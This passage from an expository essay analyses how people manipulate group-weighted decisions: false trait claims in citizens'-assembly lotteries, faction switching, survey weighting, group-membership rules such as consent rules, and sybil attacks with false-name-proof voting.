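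The researchers tested the methods on eight real pools of 161 to 1,727 volunteers and simulated larger pools by copying the volunteers. Under Leximin and Nash welfare, a person who lied about just one trait could still gain a lot as the pools grew, but with p = 2 and ℓ_∞ the gains fell quickly. The researchers also tested a simpler lie, claiming the most under-represented value of every trait. It worked well against Leximin and Nash welfare in most pools, but in two of the eight it would have hurt nearly everyone who tried it.

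The new methods have a serious flaw. In all eight pools, both p = 2 and ℓ_∞ left at least one volunteer with no chance of selection.

### Limiting both extremes

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, address this with an objective called Goldilocks, which penalises chances that are too high or too low. It minimises

max(π)/(k/n) + γ × (k/n)/min(π)

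where max(π) and min(π) are the highest and lowest chances in the pool. They mostly set γ to 1. The second term grows without limit as the lowest chance approaches zero, so Goldilocks gives everybody some chance whenever the quotas allow it.

A coalition of c liars can force the highest chance of selection to be about c times the lowest. Goldilocks puts the equal-lottery chance, k/n, in the middle of this range, so the highest chance is about √c times k/n and the lowest is about k/n divided by √c. A liar can therefore gain at most on the order of √c/n, while the worst-case gain under Leximin and Nash welfare is at least c/n. If a fixed share of the pool lies, √c/n shrinks as the pool grows, but c/n stays constant. These results require every honest volunteer to fit on some valid panel and every combination of traits in the pool to have many members.

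Small groups are common in practice, but Goldilocks did well on real data too. In seven of nine real pools, the lowest and highest selection chances it gave anyone were both within 10% of the best that any method could achieve. In the other two, the lowest chance was about 70% of the best possible. In four of the nine pools, the quotas made somebody's selection certain under every method, so comparing the highest chances there doesn't distinguish between methods.

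### Drawing from every valid panel

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, take a different approach, called maximum entropy. Their method gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. In principle, an organiser could do this by drawing ten names at random, checking the quotas and starting again if the panel fails. That would take far too long, so they use an algorithm that counts the valid panels. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies and timed out on the other eight, which all had many quotas.

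They prove that the gain from lying falls at the best possible rate under assumptions equivalent to those of Flanigan and colleagues. Their method does this with strict quotas and gives everyone who fits on a valid panel some chance of being selected, though that chance may be very small. Across 47 assemblies, the median lowest chance was 0.8%, compared with about 5% for both Leximin and Goldilocks.

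The best possible rate is also a poor guide to results in a pool of ordinary size. The table shows how each method handles the urban graduate who claims to be a rural non-graduate, with 100 volunteers and with ten times as many of each kind.

| Method | Liar's chance, 100 volunteers | Liar's chance, 1,000 volunteers | Chance of each other urban graduate, 1,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin or Nash welfare | 100% | 100% | 1 in 800 |
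| Maximum entropy | 98% | 68% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Goldilocks | 89% | 28% | 1 in 2,800 |
| p = 2 | 82% | 10% | 1 in 8,200 |
| ℓ_∞ | 45% | 5% | 1 in 16,000 |

Maximum entropy does badly here because most of the valid panels include the liar. Its result drops below that of Goldilocks only in pools of more than about 45,000 people. Goldilocks improves more slowly than its general guarantee because the honest urban graduates fit on no valid panel, a case the guarantee assumes won't happen. The last column shows that each honest urban graduate's chance falls along with the liar's.

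de Azevedo and Gölz also offer a version that keeps the individual chances set by Leximin or Goldilocks and makes everything else as random as possible. This gives more varied panels. A liar's chance of selection stays the same, however, so an organiser who combines it with Leximin keeps Leximin's weakness.

### Joining the rival group

In an assembly lottery, a person who wants a seat claims to belong to the group with better odds, but a faction that wants to win a weighted vote can gain by doing the opposite.

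Under equal group weights in the 60/40 example, B has half of the weight however many members it has, and all of them support Y. One supporter would be enough to direct all of B's weight to Y, so the other 39 are spare. If m of them register as members of A, Y's share of the total weight becomes

½ × [1 + m/(60 + m)]

Under equal group weights, Y's share rises from 50% to 57.1% if ten members of B switch groups, and to 69.7% if 39 do. Under square-root weights, B loses some weight as its members leave, but ten of them switching still raises Y's share from 45% to 48%. Under headcount weighting, Y's share stays at 40%.

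Per-head influence is an average, so it doesn't always show where one more supporter would help most. A new supporter of Y moves part of A's weight to Y if counted in A, but adds nothing to Y's total if counted in B.

B can move its spare members without loss only while A's members stay where they are. If 39 members of B have moved, leaving one, a single supporter of X who joins B takes half of B's weight.

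| Who registers in the other group | Y's share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% |
| 10 members of B | 57.1% |
| 39 members of B | 69.7% |
| 39 members of B and 1 member of A | 44.9% |
| 39 members of B and 13 members of A | 26.2% |
| Half of each group | 40% |

The last row shows the stable outcome. A faction that divides its people evenly between the two groups guarantees itself at least its headcount share, whatever the other faction does. If both do this, each group's claimed membership is 30 supporters of X and 20 of Y, and neither side can gain by moving anyone. Y then has 40% of the weight, the same as under headcount. As with unlimited splitting under square-root weights, the minority loses the protection the weights were meant to provide.

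This lie is also hard to detect, because a supporter of Y who falsely claims to belong to A looks exactly like an honest member of A who disagrees with the majority. Excluding everyone who fits that description would silence real dissenters.

### Survey weights

Pollsters use everyone's answers instead of drawing a panel, but weighting creates the same incentive. In the simplest case, a respondent's weight is

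(group's share of the population) / (group's share of the sample)

If the 100 climate volunteers were a survey sample, each less concerned person would have a weight of 20%/4%, or 5, and everyone else would have a weight of 80%/96%, or 0.83. These weights have the same ratio as the assembly's odds of 50% and 8.3%. If one person falsely claimed to be less concerned, that group's weight would fall to 4, but the liar would still count for almost five times as much as before.

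Flanigan and colleagues measure the skew of a pool as the difference between its largest and smallest weights of this kind across all traits with quotas. This skew ranged from about 3 to 15 in their eight pools and closely matched how much a liar could gain under ℓ_∞. Recruiting more people from the scarce group therefore reduces the incentive to lie. If 12 of the 100 climate volunteers were less concerned, a false claim would raise a person's chance from 9% to 15%.

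Someone who falsely claimed several scarce traits could get as large a weight as the 19-year-old in the 2016 tracking poll, who sometimes counted 30 times as much as the average respondent. A cap on weights would limit such a person's influence, but would also leave genuine members of scarce groups under-represented.

Bogus respondents can do similar damage. According to Pew Research Center, they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. Suppose young adults are 20% of the population, and a sample of 1,000 people contains 70 genuine young adults and 30 bogus ones. Each of these 100 gets a weight of 2, so the bogus respondents are 3% of the sample but supply 6% of the weighted answers overall and 30% of those attributed to young adults. They also hide part of the shortage of young respondents, because the pollster sees 100 instead of 70. The arithmetic is the same whether the bogus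 respondents are careless people or machine-generated.

AI developers who weight raters by self-reported traits face both problems. If they base the weights on a quota lottery, as Sana and colleagues did, a false claim that improves a rater's odds also gives that rater's judgements more weight.

### Traits that can and can't be checked

One response is to set quotas only for traits that organisers can check, such as age or address. This rules out quotas for attitudes such as worry about climate change, which no document can prove. According to Baharav and Flanigan, assembly organisers report that people who lie usually claim to belong to more marginalised groups, especially when the identity is difficult to verify or challenge. The people who lie usually appear to act alone. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody knows how many lies go unnoticed.

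People care a lot about traits that organisers can't check. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked people in the UK which of two invented candidates would represent them better. For a general assembly, sharing the respondent's political party mattered most. For a climate assembly, concern about climate change mattered more than any demographic trait, but party mattered even more when respondents could see both a candidate's party and their level of climate concern.

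The researchers then tested whether quotas on other traits would also balance climate concern. They used each of four schemes to draw 250 panels of 40 people from a pool of 1,151 survey respondents. For each panel, they measured the share of members who would have to be replaced for its levels of climate concern to match the pool's.

| Quotas | Average mismatch | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random draw) | 9.39% | 3.8 |
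| Seven demographic traits | 9.45% | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits and party | 9.10% | 3.6 |
| Seven demographic traits, party and climate concern | 3.53% | 1.4 |

Kalayci and colleagues found that demographic quotas were no better than a random draw, and that adding a quota for party barely helped, even though party and climate concern were moderately correlated in the pool. Neither scheme showed a consistent benefit when they changed the panel size or the tolerance of the quotas. They conclude that organisers who want a panel to reflect a particular opinion may need a quota for that opinion.

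However, the test leaves out the difference between volunteers and the population, which gives people a reason to lie in a real assembly. The panels only had to match the pool they were drawn from, so a random draw was already representative on average, and quotas could only reduce random error. In a real assembly, demographic quotas might also correct some of the difference in opinion between volunteers and the population, but the experiment can't show how much.

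When the pool matches the population, a quota on climate concern would also give people little reason to lie. If 20 of the 100 climate volunteers were less concerned, everyone would have a 10% chance of selection, and falsely claiming to be less concerned would lower a person's chance to 2/21, or 9.5%. An opinion quota is most open to lies when the organisers need it to correct a large skew in the pool.

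Flanigan and colleagues suggest dropping quotas for heavily skewed traits. That removes the incentive to lie about them, but in the climate example it would leave less concerned people with an average of 0.4 seats, the same as if 16 people had lied. Baharav and Flanigan propose identifying which uncheckable traits are safer to protect in a particular pool. An organiser could use past pools to calculate how much lying about each trait would have raised a person's chance of selection, then focus recruitment and checking on the traits with the largest gains.

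## Deciding who belongs to a group

Someone has to settle disputes over who belongs to a group, and this gives them a way to manipulate the result.

### Who gets to decide

Under self-declaration, each participant decides for themselves. This is cheap and turns nobody away, but it lets people move to whichever group suits them.

If a group's existing members decide who belongs, the majority gains power over the minority. Suppose groups A and B have equal weight, everyone in A supports X, and B's 40 members split 10 for X and 30 for Y. Y then has 37.5% of the total weight. If the 30 rule that the other ten don't belong, and the organiser counts those ten in A instead, B becomes unanimous for Y and Y's share rises to 50%.

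If all 100 participants decide who belongs to each group, the largest faction controls every group's membership. A's 60 members can vote 40 of their own into B, which cuts Y's share to 25%.

Requiring documents such as birth certificates makes casual lying harder. It also gives power to the office that issues them and to whoever chose which documents count, and it excludes people whose families never had the papers.

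An outside panel can consider cases that no document covers, but whoever appoints the panel and writes its criteria holds its power. A panel is also vulnerable because it is small. An attacker who sways three members of a five-person panel can decide a case.

### The theory of "Who is a J?"

Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, turned this into a problem in social choice theory. They had real disputes in mind, such as who counts as a Sikh when Sikhs are the legal guardians of certain temples. In their model, everyone lists the people they consider members of a group J, and may include themselves. A rule turns the lists into one official membership. They consider five conditions, or axioms:

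- Consensus: a person whom everyone lists is in, and a person whom nobody lists is out.
- Symmetry: two people in identical positions, as judges and as candidates, get the same result.
- Monotonicity: gaining a supporter never costs a member their place, and losing one never gets an outsider in.
- Independence: whether a person is in depends only on what people think of that person and on who else is in.
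- The liberal principle: if anyone claims to belong, the group can't be empty, and if anyone says they don't belong, it can't include everybody.

Only self-declaration, called the liberal rule, satisfies all five conditions. To see why, suppose a rule rejects Ivy, who says she belongs. By monotonicity, it still rejects her if nobody else lists her. Let M be the set of people it admits in that case.

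Now change the lists so that Ivy and each person in M list only themselves, and everyone else lists nobody. Consensus keeps everyone else out. Symmetry requires the rule to treat Ivy and the people in M alike, and under the liberal principle they can't all be out, so they are all in. But opinions about Ivy haven't changed, and neither has the rest of the membership. By independence, she must still be out, which is a contradiction.

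Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, found that symmetry, independence and the liberal principle are enough, because the other two axioms follow from them. Kasher and Rubinstein had offered an example of a rule meant to break only consensus. Sung and Dimitrov showed that it also breaks the liberal principle, because if three people all submit empty lists, it admits all three.

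Kasher and Rubinstein describe their work as a logical exercise, and the theorem is not an argument for self-declaration. Anyone who dislikes the result can look for an axiom to reject. When groups have weights, the liberal principle is an obvious candidate. It requires a group to have a member even if only one person claims to belong and everyone else rejects the claim. If two groups had equal weights, that member would control half of the decision.

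*Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems* (Fioravanti and Tohmé, 2019) replaces the liberal principle with other limits on each person's sphere of influence. Some of these limits lead to different rules, and one leads to an impossibility result.

### Dictators and oligarchies

Kasher and Rubinstein also consider a case where everybody agrees that the group includes at least one person and excludes at least one. The official membership list must then do the same. They keep consensus and use a stricter form of independence, under which a person's membership depends only on opinions about that person. The only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's list becomes the official one. Saporiti (2011) gives a direct proof in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*.

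Majority voting fails here even with three people. If their lists of members are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, each person gets two of the three votes, so all three are included even though each of them thought someone was outside the group.

Many weighted schemes need a full partition of the participants. Suppose each person proposes a partition and a rule combines the proposals into one. The rule must put two people together whenever everyone does, and its decision about a pair must depend only on opinions about that pair. Kasher and Rubinstein use an earlier theorem to show that the only such rules are oligarchies, in which two people share a group only if every member of a fixed set of judges puts them together.

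An oligarchy that includes everyone gives each participant a veto over every group. In the 60/40 example, one supporter of X could report that no two people belong together. The rule would then create 100 groups of one, and Y would drop from 50% to its headcount share of 40%.

Adding more groups doesn't give designers much more freedom. Cho and Ju (2020), in *Group identification*, study rules that decide the membership of several groups at once without letting opinions about one group affect another. Of the rules that remain, the liberal rule is the only one they call "democratic". Allowing partial membership gives designers more freedom. Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019), in *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems*, let people report degrees of membership and avoid some of the original impossibility results. An organiser could then split one person's support between two groups, though people could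 still exaggerate their degree of membership when it suits them.

### Consent rules

Between self-declaration and majority voting are the consent rules, which Samet and Schmeidler (2003) introduced in *Between liberalism and democracy*. They use two thresholds:

- If you say you belong, you are in when at least s people agree, counting yourself.
- If you say you don't belong, you are out when at least t people agree, counting yourself.

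Suppose five people judge themselves and one another. Each row shows one person's opinions.

| Judge | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | in | in | out | in | in |
| Ben | in | in | out | in | out |
| Cleo | in | out | in | in | in |
| Dan | in | in | out | out | out |
| Eve | in | out | out | in | out |
| Number who say "in" | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Ana, Ben and Cleo say they belong. Dan and Eve say they don't, although the other four all think Dan does.

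| Thresholds | Members |
|---|---|
| s = 1, t = 1 (self-declaration) | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| s = 1, t = 2 | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan |
| s = 3, t = 1 | Ana, Ben |
| s = 3, t = 3 (majority) | Ana, Ben, Dan |

Raising s removes Cleo, whom nobody else accepts as a member. Raising t brings in Dan against his will, because only he says he is out.

The thresholds must satisfy s + t ≤ n + 2, where n is the number of people. Otherwise, a person can sometimes get the result they want by claiming the opposite. Suppose there are five people, with s = 4 and t = 4. Ben's claim to belong fails because only three people, including him, support it. If he instead says he doesn't belong, only three people, including him, agree, so he gets in.

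Samet and Schmeidler's 1998 working paper, which has the same title, covers the case where s and t are equal. The rule is then equivalent to a weighted vote on each person, in which that person has n − 2s + 2 votes and everyone else has one. Among five people, a person's opinion of their own membership counts for five votes when s = 1, three when s = 2 and one when s = 3.

Equal thresholds make sense if wrongly admitting someone is as bad as wrongly excluding them. In *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2021) suggest a small t when membership is a privilege and a small s when it is a duty. For a group with extra weight, s = 3 and t = 1 would mean that each claim to membership needs the backing of two other people, and that anyone can decline membership.

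A threshold of this kind can stop a lone liar but does little against an organised faction. If all 100 participants in the 60/40 example can vouch for one another, B's genuine members can supply at most 40 supporters for each claim, while A's members can supply 60 for a false one. A can therefore meet any threshold that B can meet by itself, and a threshold above 40 lets A veto membership in B.

### Letting the group define itself

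The obvious remedy, counting only the opinions of B's members, requires already knowing who they are. Samet and Schmeidler try two ways around this circularity in a working paper. One requires that outsiders can't change the result by changing their opinions about members. The other uses the same rule to identify the members and the people entitled to decide who the members are, and requires the two sets to match.

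Under each version, self-declaration is the only rule that also satisfies monotonicity, independence and equal treatment of "in" and "out". A group's right to define itself then amounts to each person's right to decide whether they belong. A designer who wants members to screen newcomers has to give up at least one of those three conditions.

Asa Kasher's earlier procedure doesn't satisfy the liberal principle. It starts with everyone whom all participants accept, then adds anyone accepted by at least one person already in, and repeats until nobody new qualifies. In the five-person example, it starts with Ana, who brings in Ben, Dan and Eve. None of them accepts Cleo, so she stays out. Kasher didn't think fairness always requires self-determination, and he and Rubinstein give professional groups as an example where it doesn't.

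Small changes can have large effects under this procedure. If Eve stops accepting Ana, nobody has unanimous support, so the group is empty. If Ana accepts Cleo, everybody joins the group. A variant starts with everyone who claims to belong, so one false claimant can admit any number of friends. Junker notes in *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* (2022) that both versions often produce a group that is either empty or very large.

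A stricter procedure, which Kasher and Rubinstein mention as an example, also starts with the people everyone accepts. It then adds only people who claim to belong and whom all current members accept. Here it admits Ana and Ben. The procedure violates independence, because a change of opinion about one person can change who judges another. It also gives early members a veto, which they can use to keep out people who disagree with them.

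### Do people report honestly?

Samet and Schmeidler's working paper shows that, under its consent rules, nobody gains by misreporting who they want in the group, as long as each person's wish to have someone in or out doesn't depend on who else is in.

Group weights violate that condition. When the groups have equal weight, B's spare members help Y more if they are counted in A, so whether Y's supporters want a particular person in B depends on who is already in B.

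The result also concerns the list that people want, which may differ from the list they believe is true. If a supporter of X does not belong to B but wants to be counted in it, they report that wish honestly by falsely claiming to belong.

### Control and bribery

So far the participants and their opinions have been fixed, but an outsider may try to change them. In a control attack, the outsider adds participants, excludes some, or splits the selection into two stages. In a bribery attack, the outsider persuades people to change their opinions, with or without money. *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (Junker, 2022) surveys how hard it is to plan each attack. The table covers attacks on consent rules by an outsider who wants particular people included in the group.

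| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding participants | Impossible if s = 1, hard if s is 2 or more |
| Excluding participants | Impossible if t = 1, easy if t = 2, hard if t is 3 or more |
| Splitting the selection into two stages | Impossible if t = 1, hard if t is 2 or more |
| Persuading whole people, who may change all their opinions | Easy if s = t = 1, hard otherwise |
| Changing single opinions | Always easy |

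"Hard" again means NP-hard, which is much weaker protection than "impossible". With s = 1, everyone who claims to belong is already in, so extra supporters can't help them. With t = 1, anyone who says they are out stays out, and excluding voters can only reduce support for the others.

A rule can be immune to one aim but vulnerable to the opposite one. With s = 3 and t = 1, excluding participants can't get anyone in, but it can push members out. Ben has exactly three supporters, including himself, so an organiser who excludes Dan removes Ben as well. Adding participants does the opposite, since two new friends are enough to get Cleo in. If the new participants can be fake accounts, the rule also needs some proof that each account is a distinct person.

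An attacker who changes single opinions can plan easily because each opinion affects only one person's membership. As Boehmer and colleagues explain, the attacker can take the targets one at a time and buy the cheapest missing opinions for each. Planning is harder when the attacker persuades people to change all their opinions, because one person can vouch for many targets and the attacker has to find the smallest set of people who cover every target.

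As with splitting in weighted voting, this worst-case hardness gives small groups little protection. Among five people there are only 31 possible sets to persuade. Junker shows that with t = 1, an attacker whose targets already claim to belong never needs to persuade more than s people. With 100 people and s = 3, that leaves 166,750 sets, which a laptop can check quickly. The problem becomes hard only if s grows with the group. Even with a large s, an attacker who cares about only a few people can use faster methods.

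The attacker may not need to compute anything. With t = 1, any s people who agree to accept everybody will get every claimant in, and computation only helps the attacker find a cheaper set. To protect against this, a designer should require many people to agree, or choose thresholds that make the attack impossible.

Boehmer and colleagues suggest that these calculations are better used to measure how secure a result is. With s = 3 and t = 1, Cleo is two opinions short of membership. Ben would lose his place if one other person changed their mind, while Ana would lose hers only if three did. An organiser could look more closely at cases like Ben's before relying on the list.

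### Punjab, Brazil and Hungary

In colonial Punjab, the Land Alienation Act of 1900 made it harder for members of listed "agricultural tribes" to sell land to anyone outside those tribes. This gave buyers from unlisted castes a reason to claim they belonged to a listed one. Officials drew up the list, so leaders of an unlisted caste could also lobby to have the whole caste added, which checking individual claims would not have prevented.

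Brazil's 2012 quota law reserves half of the places at federal universities for students from public schools. Within that half, it sets aside places for Black, brown and Indigenous applicants in line with their share of the state's population. Universities at first relied largely on applicants' own declarations, and many later added panels to check them. Because the aim is to help people who face discrimination for their appearance, the panels generally judge how an applicant looks, and having a Black grandparent isn't enough to qualify.

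Such judgements can be inconsistent. In 2007, before the national law, the University of Brasília assessed applicants from photographs. It accepted one identical twin as Black and rejected the other.

A 1993 Hungarian law created elected self-governments for national and ethnic minorities, and at first any local voter could help choose them. In a village with 50 Roma voters and 500 others, a small share of the others could outvote the Roma when electing Roma representatives. People could also run as candidates for a minority they didn't belong to, which Hungarians called "ethno-business".

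A 2005 reform limited voting to people who registered as members of the minority and required minority organisations to nominate the candidates. Registration still relied on self-declaration, so the reform stopped casual outsiders but not determined ones. The nomination rule gave established organisations more control over who could stand. A 2011 law then made local elections depend on how many residents had declared the identity in the census, which gave people a political reason to declare it or not.

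### The costs of checking

The main objection to verification is that it excludes genuine members. When most claims are honest, even an accurate check can reject more genuine members than false claimants. Suppose 1,000 people claim an identity, 50 of them falsely, and a panel correctly judges 90% of the genuine members and 90% of the false claimants. It rejects 95 genuine members and 45 false claimants, so about two thirds of the people it rejects are genuine.

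The overall result can hide the harm of rejecting real members. In the case where ten members of A claim to belong to B, Y's share falls from 50% to 40% under equal weights. If the same panel rejects nine of them and four of B's real members, and the organiser counts all 13 in A, Y gets 52%. That is close to the 50% that honest labels would give, so a reviewer who looks only at the final shares would miss the four people whom the panel told they aren't who they say they are.

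Membership checks also tend to wrongly reject particular kinds of people. Document checks exclude members who lack good records, and judgements of appearance exclude those who don't look typical. A panel of established members may reject dissenters. An appeal to different judges can correct some of these mistakes, and an organiser can limit the harm by checking only claims that would increase a person's influence.

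Requiring proof of membership also reduces privacy. Proof of religion, ancestry, disability or sexuality can put people in danger if it leaks, and some genuine members will stay away rather than provide it. An organiser can reduce the risk by asking a trusted body to confirm only that someone is eligible, without passing on the evidence. That body could then make false confirmations, so it needs auditing.

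People can also have honest reasons to change the identity they report. They may convert, learn about their ancestry or stop hiding something they have long known. A rule that treats every change as fraud punishes them along with the liars. A milder option is a waiting period, in which the organiser records the new identity at once but applies its weight only to decisions announced after the change. This removes the gain from switching for a vote that has already been announced, though honest people also have to wait, and a patient faction can still switch in advance.

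### Strategic claims and new openness

A new benefit may give genuine members a reason to declare an identity they used to keep quiet, so a rise in claims doesn't show that people are lying. Suppose 5% of people report an identity on official forms, but 8% do so in an anonymous survey that offers no benefit. If the official figure rises to 9% after a quota begins, up to three points of the increase could come from people who already held the identity in private. The remaining point needs another explanation, such as false claims, new identification or survey error.

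Comparing places or groups with and without the benefit also helps. Claims should rise in both if stigma is falling generally, but mainly where the benefit applies if people are claiming the identity to get it. In Punjab, this would mean comparing how listed and unlisted castes grew in the census before and after the act.

An organiser can also run an experiment in which a random half of the participants answer the identity question before they hear about the extra weight, and the other half answer it afterwards. The difference in how many claim membership shows how many people respond to the incentive, but some of them may be genuine members who now see a reason to identify themselves.

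To separate these people from false claimants, the organiser needs evidence from settings where the claim brought no advantage. Useful evidence includes what people said about themselves years earlier, their siblings' answers, and whether they keep the identity after the benefit ends. None of this is conclusive for an individual, because someone may have hidden an identity from their own family, and a liar may keep up a claim to avoid suspicion. Such evidence is more reliable for estimating how many claims are strategic than for identifying who made them, so it gives stronger grounds for changing the weights than for expelling particular people.

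## Keeping each person to one account

A membership rule can determine which group an account belongs to, but not whether two accounts belong to the same person. Someone who opens 20 accounts and answers the identity questions convincingly is counted as 20 members. Such duplicate accounts are called sybils, and computer scientists have studied them for longer than social choice theorists have.

### Why open participation lets fakes in

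The original problem came from peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files for one another without a central server. Such a network may keep several copies of a file in case one computer fails or cheats. The copies are no protection if one person secretly owns all the computers that hold them. Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network can't rule this out without a trusted authority to issue identities.

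Without an authority, participants can test newcomers themselves or rely on others to vouch for them. The test has to be something one person couldn't pass for two accounts, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. But it must also be easy enough for the genuine participant with the least computing power. If an old phone can pass, someone with 50 times its computing power can pass 50 times. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can reuse the same computer to pass under one name after another, without limit.

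Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs the support of q existing accounts, q colluders can admit any number of fakes. Under the consent rule with s = 3, two colluders are enough, because each fake also vouches for itself. The honest participants must also run their tests simultaneously. If 100 honest participants test newcomers at different times and each newcomer needs five vouchers, an attacker with the resources for one identity can pass the tests of 20 separate groups of five in turn and gain 20 accounts.

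Douceur concludes that the conditions for keeping fake identities out are unrealistic in a large system. His proofs concern computers, but a long questionnaire or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for machines) has much the same weakness, because someone with more time or paid helpers can pass it more times.

Many systems implicitly depend on an authority. A website that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies to make numbers hard to collect. Douceur warns that a change outside the system can remove such protection. For example, some networks of his time identified computers by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature would have made those addresses easier to change.

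An authority also needs a way to tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it reviewed either proposed certification or described the problem without solving it. It points out that Douceur gives no method to ensure that the authority issues each person only one identity.

### Where a fake account counts most

Group weights give some fake accounts much more influence than others. Suppose a group of 900 people and a group of 100 have equal weight, and each is evenly split between X and Y. One fake supporter of Y in the small group raises Y's overall share by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is about nine times the effect of a fake supporter in the large group, because each member of the small group has nine times the weight.

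The table shows what happens if Y's supporters create 50 fake accounts.

| Where the 50 fakes register | Y under headcount | Y under square root | Y under equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group of 900 | 52.4% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| In the group of 100 | 52.4% | 54.8% | 58.3% |
| As a new group | 52.4% | 57.5% | 66.7% |

Under equal weights, a single account that founds its own group raises Y to 66.7%, just as the new group of 50 accounts does. A faction would need 200 fakes in the group of 100, or 1,800 in the group of 900, to get the same result. A fixed list of groups or a minimum group size limits both this attack and splitting.

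Fake participants seem to target scarce groups. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* lists unusually many people claiming to belong to highly under-represented groups as a warning sign. An organiser who can check only some accounts should therefore start with the small groups, although this puts most of the burden of proof on the people the weights were meant to help.

### Rules under which fakes are useless

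An organiser could instead allow fake accounts and choose a false-name-proof voting rule, meaning one where nobody gains by taking part under several identities. Majority voting is not false-name-proof, because one extra vote can break a tie.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) adds two modest requirements: the rule must treat all options alike, and nobody should ever do better by not voting. With two options, the most responsive rule that meets all the requirements chooses an option if every vote is for it, and otherwise tosses a coin. The only other rules that meet them sometimes ignore the votes and choose at random.

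Suppose a rule for choosing between X and Y never rewards people for voting under false names or staying at home. Once one person has voted for X, another vote for X can't raise X's chance of winning, because the first voter could then gain by casting it under a false name. It can't lower X's chance either, because a genuine newcomer who prefers X would then do better to stay at home. The same is true of Y, so once each option has a vote, further votes make no difference. A 60–40 vote must therefore have the same result as a 1–1 vote, which has to be a coin toss if the rule treats X and Y alike.

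This also holds when participants report their own groups. If they can add fake members to any group, the same argument applies to the votes in every group, so the result remains a coin toss whatever the weights.

With more than two options, Conitzer's rule draws two at random and then applies the unanimity test to that pair. Suppose everyone ranks X first, Y second and Z third. X wins only two thirds of the time, because the rule draws Y and Z the other third.

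### Making extra votes expensive

Conitzer's result assumes that fake votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that each person's first vote is free and every further vote costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to that person. When both options have some support, their best rule gives the leading option a chance of

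min(1, ½ + c × lead)

Each extra vote raises an option's chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. In the 60/40 example, X leads by 20 votes. X wins 70% of the time if c is 0.01, and always wins if c is at least 0.025. If winning is worth $100 to each voter, c can be set to 0.025 as long as a fake vote costs at least $2.50. In larger electorates, close results become rarer and the rule almost always agrees with an honest majority vote.

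This works much less well when voters can share the cost. If 60 people split the price of one fake vote, each pays only c/60, but all of them benefit. Wagman and Conitzer's best rule against such coalitions gives X a chance of

½ + c × (1/40 + 1/41 + … + 1/59)

At c = 0.025, that is only 51%. X wins for certain only if a fake vote costs about $122, more than winning is worth to any one supporter. In large electorates where the majority has less than two thirds of the vote, the coalition rule chooses the minority's option at least 40% of the time at c = 0.1. The coalition result is more relevant because organised factions are the main concern with group weights.

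Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, treat the cost of an identity as a design variable. They point out that economists usually assume, in effect, that fake identities are infinitely expensive, while researchers who study false-name-proofness mostly assume they are free.

In one of their examples, a $10 reward is split equally among all accounts, each account costs $0.10, and other people hold three. A newcomer earns $2.40 after costs with one account and $3.80 with two. The newcomer does best with 14 accounts, which earn about $6.80 after costs. To make a second account unprofitable, the fee would have to be $1.50 per account, which would take 60% of an honest newcomer's $2.50 share.

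They also study rules that shrink the total reward as more accounts appear. If accounts are free, the payment per account has to fall by at least half with each added account, or a person could earn more by opening a second one. Four participants could then receive at most $5 of the $10 in total, and ten participants less than 20 cents in total.

A fee is also hard to set under group weights. In the example with groups of 900 and 100, the fee needed to deter a fake member is about nine times higher in the small group than in the large one. Charging everybody the higher fee excludes poorer people, and charging it only in the small group makes that group's genuine members pay for their own protection.

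The organiser may not control the price of an extra account. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell worker accounts for Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note that the price of such accounts depends on supply and demand. They also show that some rules that otherwise resist fake accounts fail when an attacker can commit those accounts to a strategy in advance, for instance through a self-executing contract on a blockchain.

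### Requiring a supermajority for change

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon instead accept some fakes but limit the damage they can do. In a vote on whether to change the status quo, they require that fakes cannot impose a change most genuine voters don't want, and that genuine voters can still make a change if they all agree.

Suppose a share s of all votes is fake, so the genuine share is 1 − s. In the worst case for the first requirement, every fake supports the change. If the change gets a share v of all votes, its genuine support is v − s, which must be more than half of the genuine votes:

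v − s > (1 − s)/2, so v > (1 + s)/2

In the worst case for the second requirement, every fake opposes the change. Genuine voters can then supply at most 1 − s, which must exceed the threshold:

1 − s > (1 + s)/2, so s < 1/3

| Fake share of votes | Change needs more than | Genuine support needed if all fakes oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
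| One third | 66.7% | Impossible |

*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) proves that no rule can get past the one-third limit. Suppose 33 of 99 votes are fake, and the count is 66 for change and 33 against. The 66 votes for change could come from all the genuine voters, or from 33 genuine voters and the 33 fakes, with the other 33 genuine voters opposed. The rule should allow the change in the first case and block it in the second, but it can't do both because the counts are identical.

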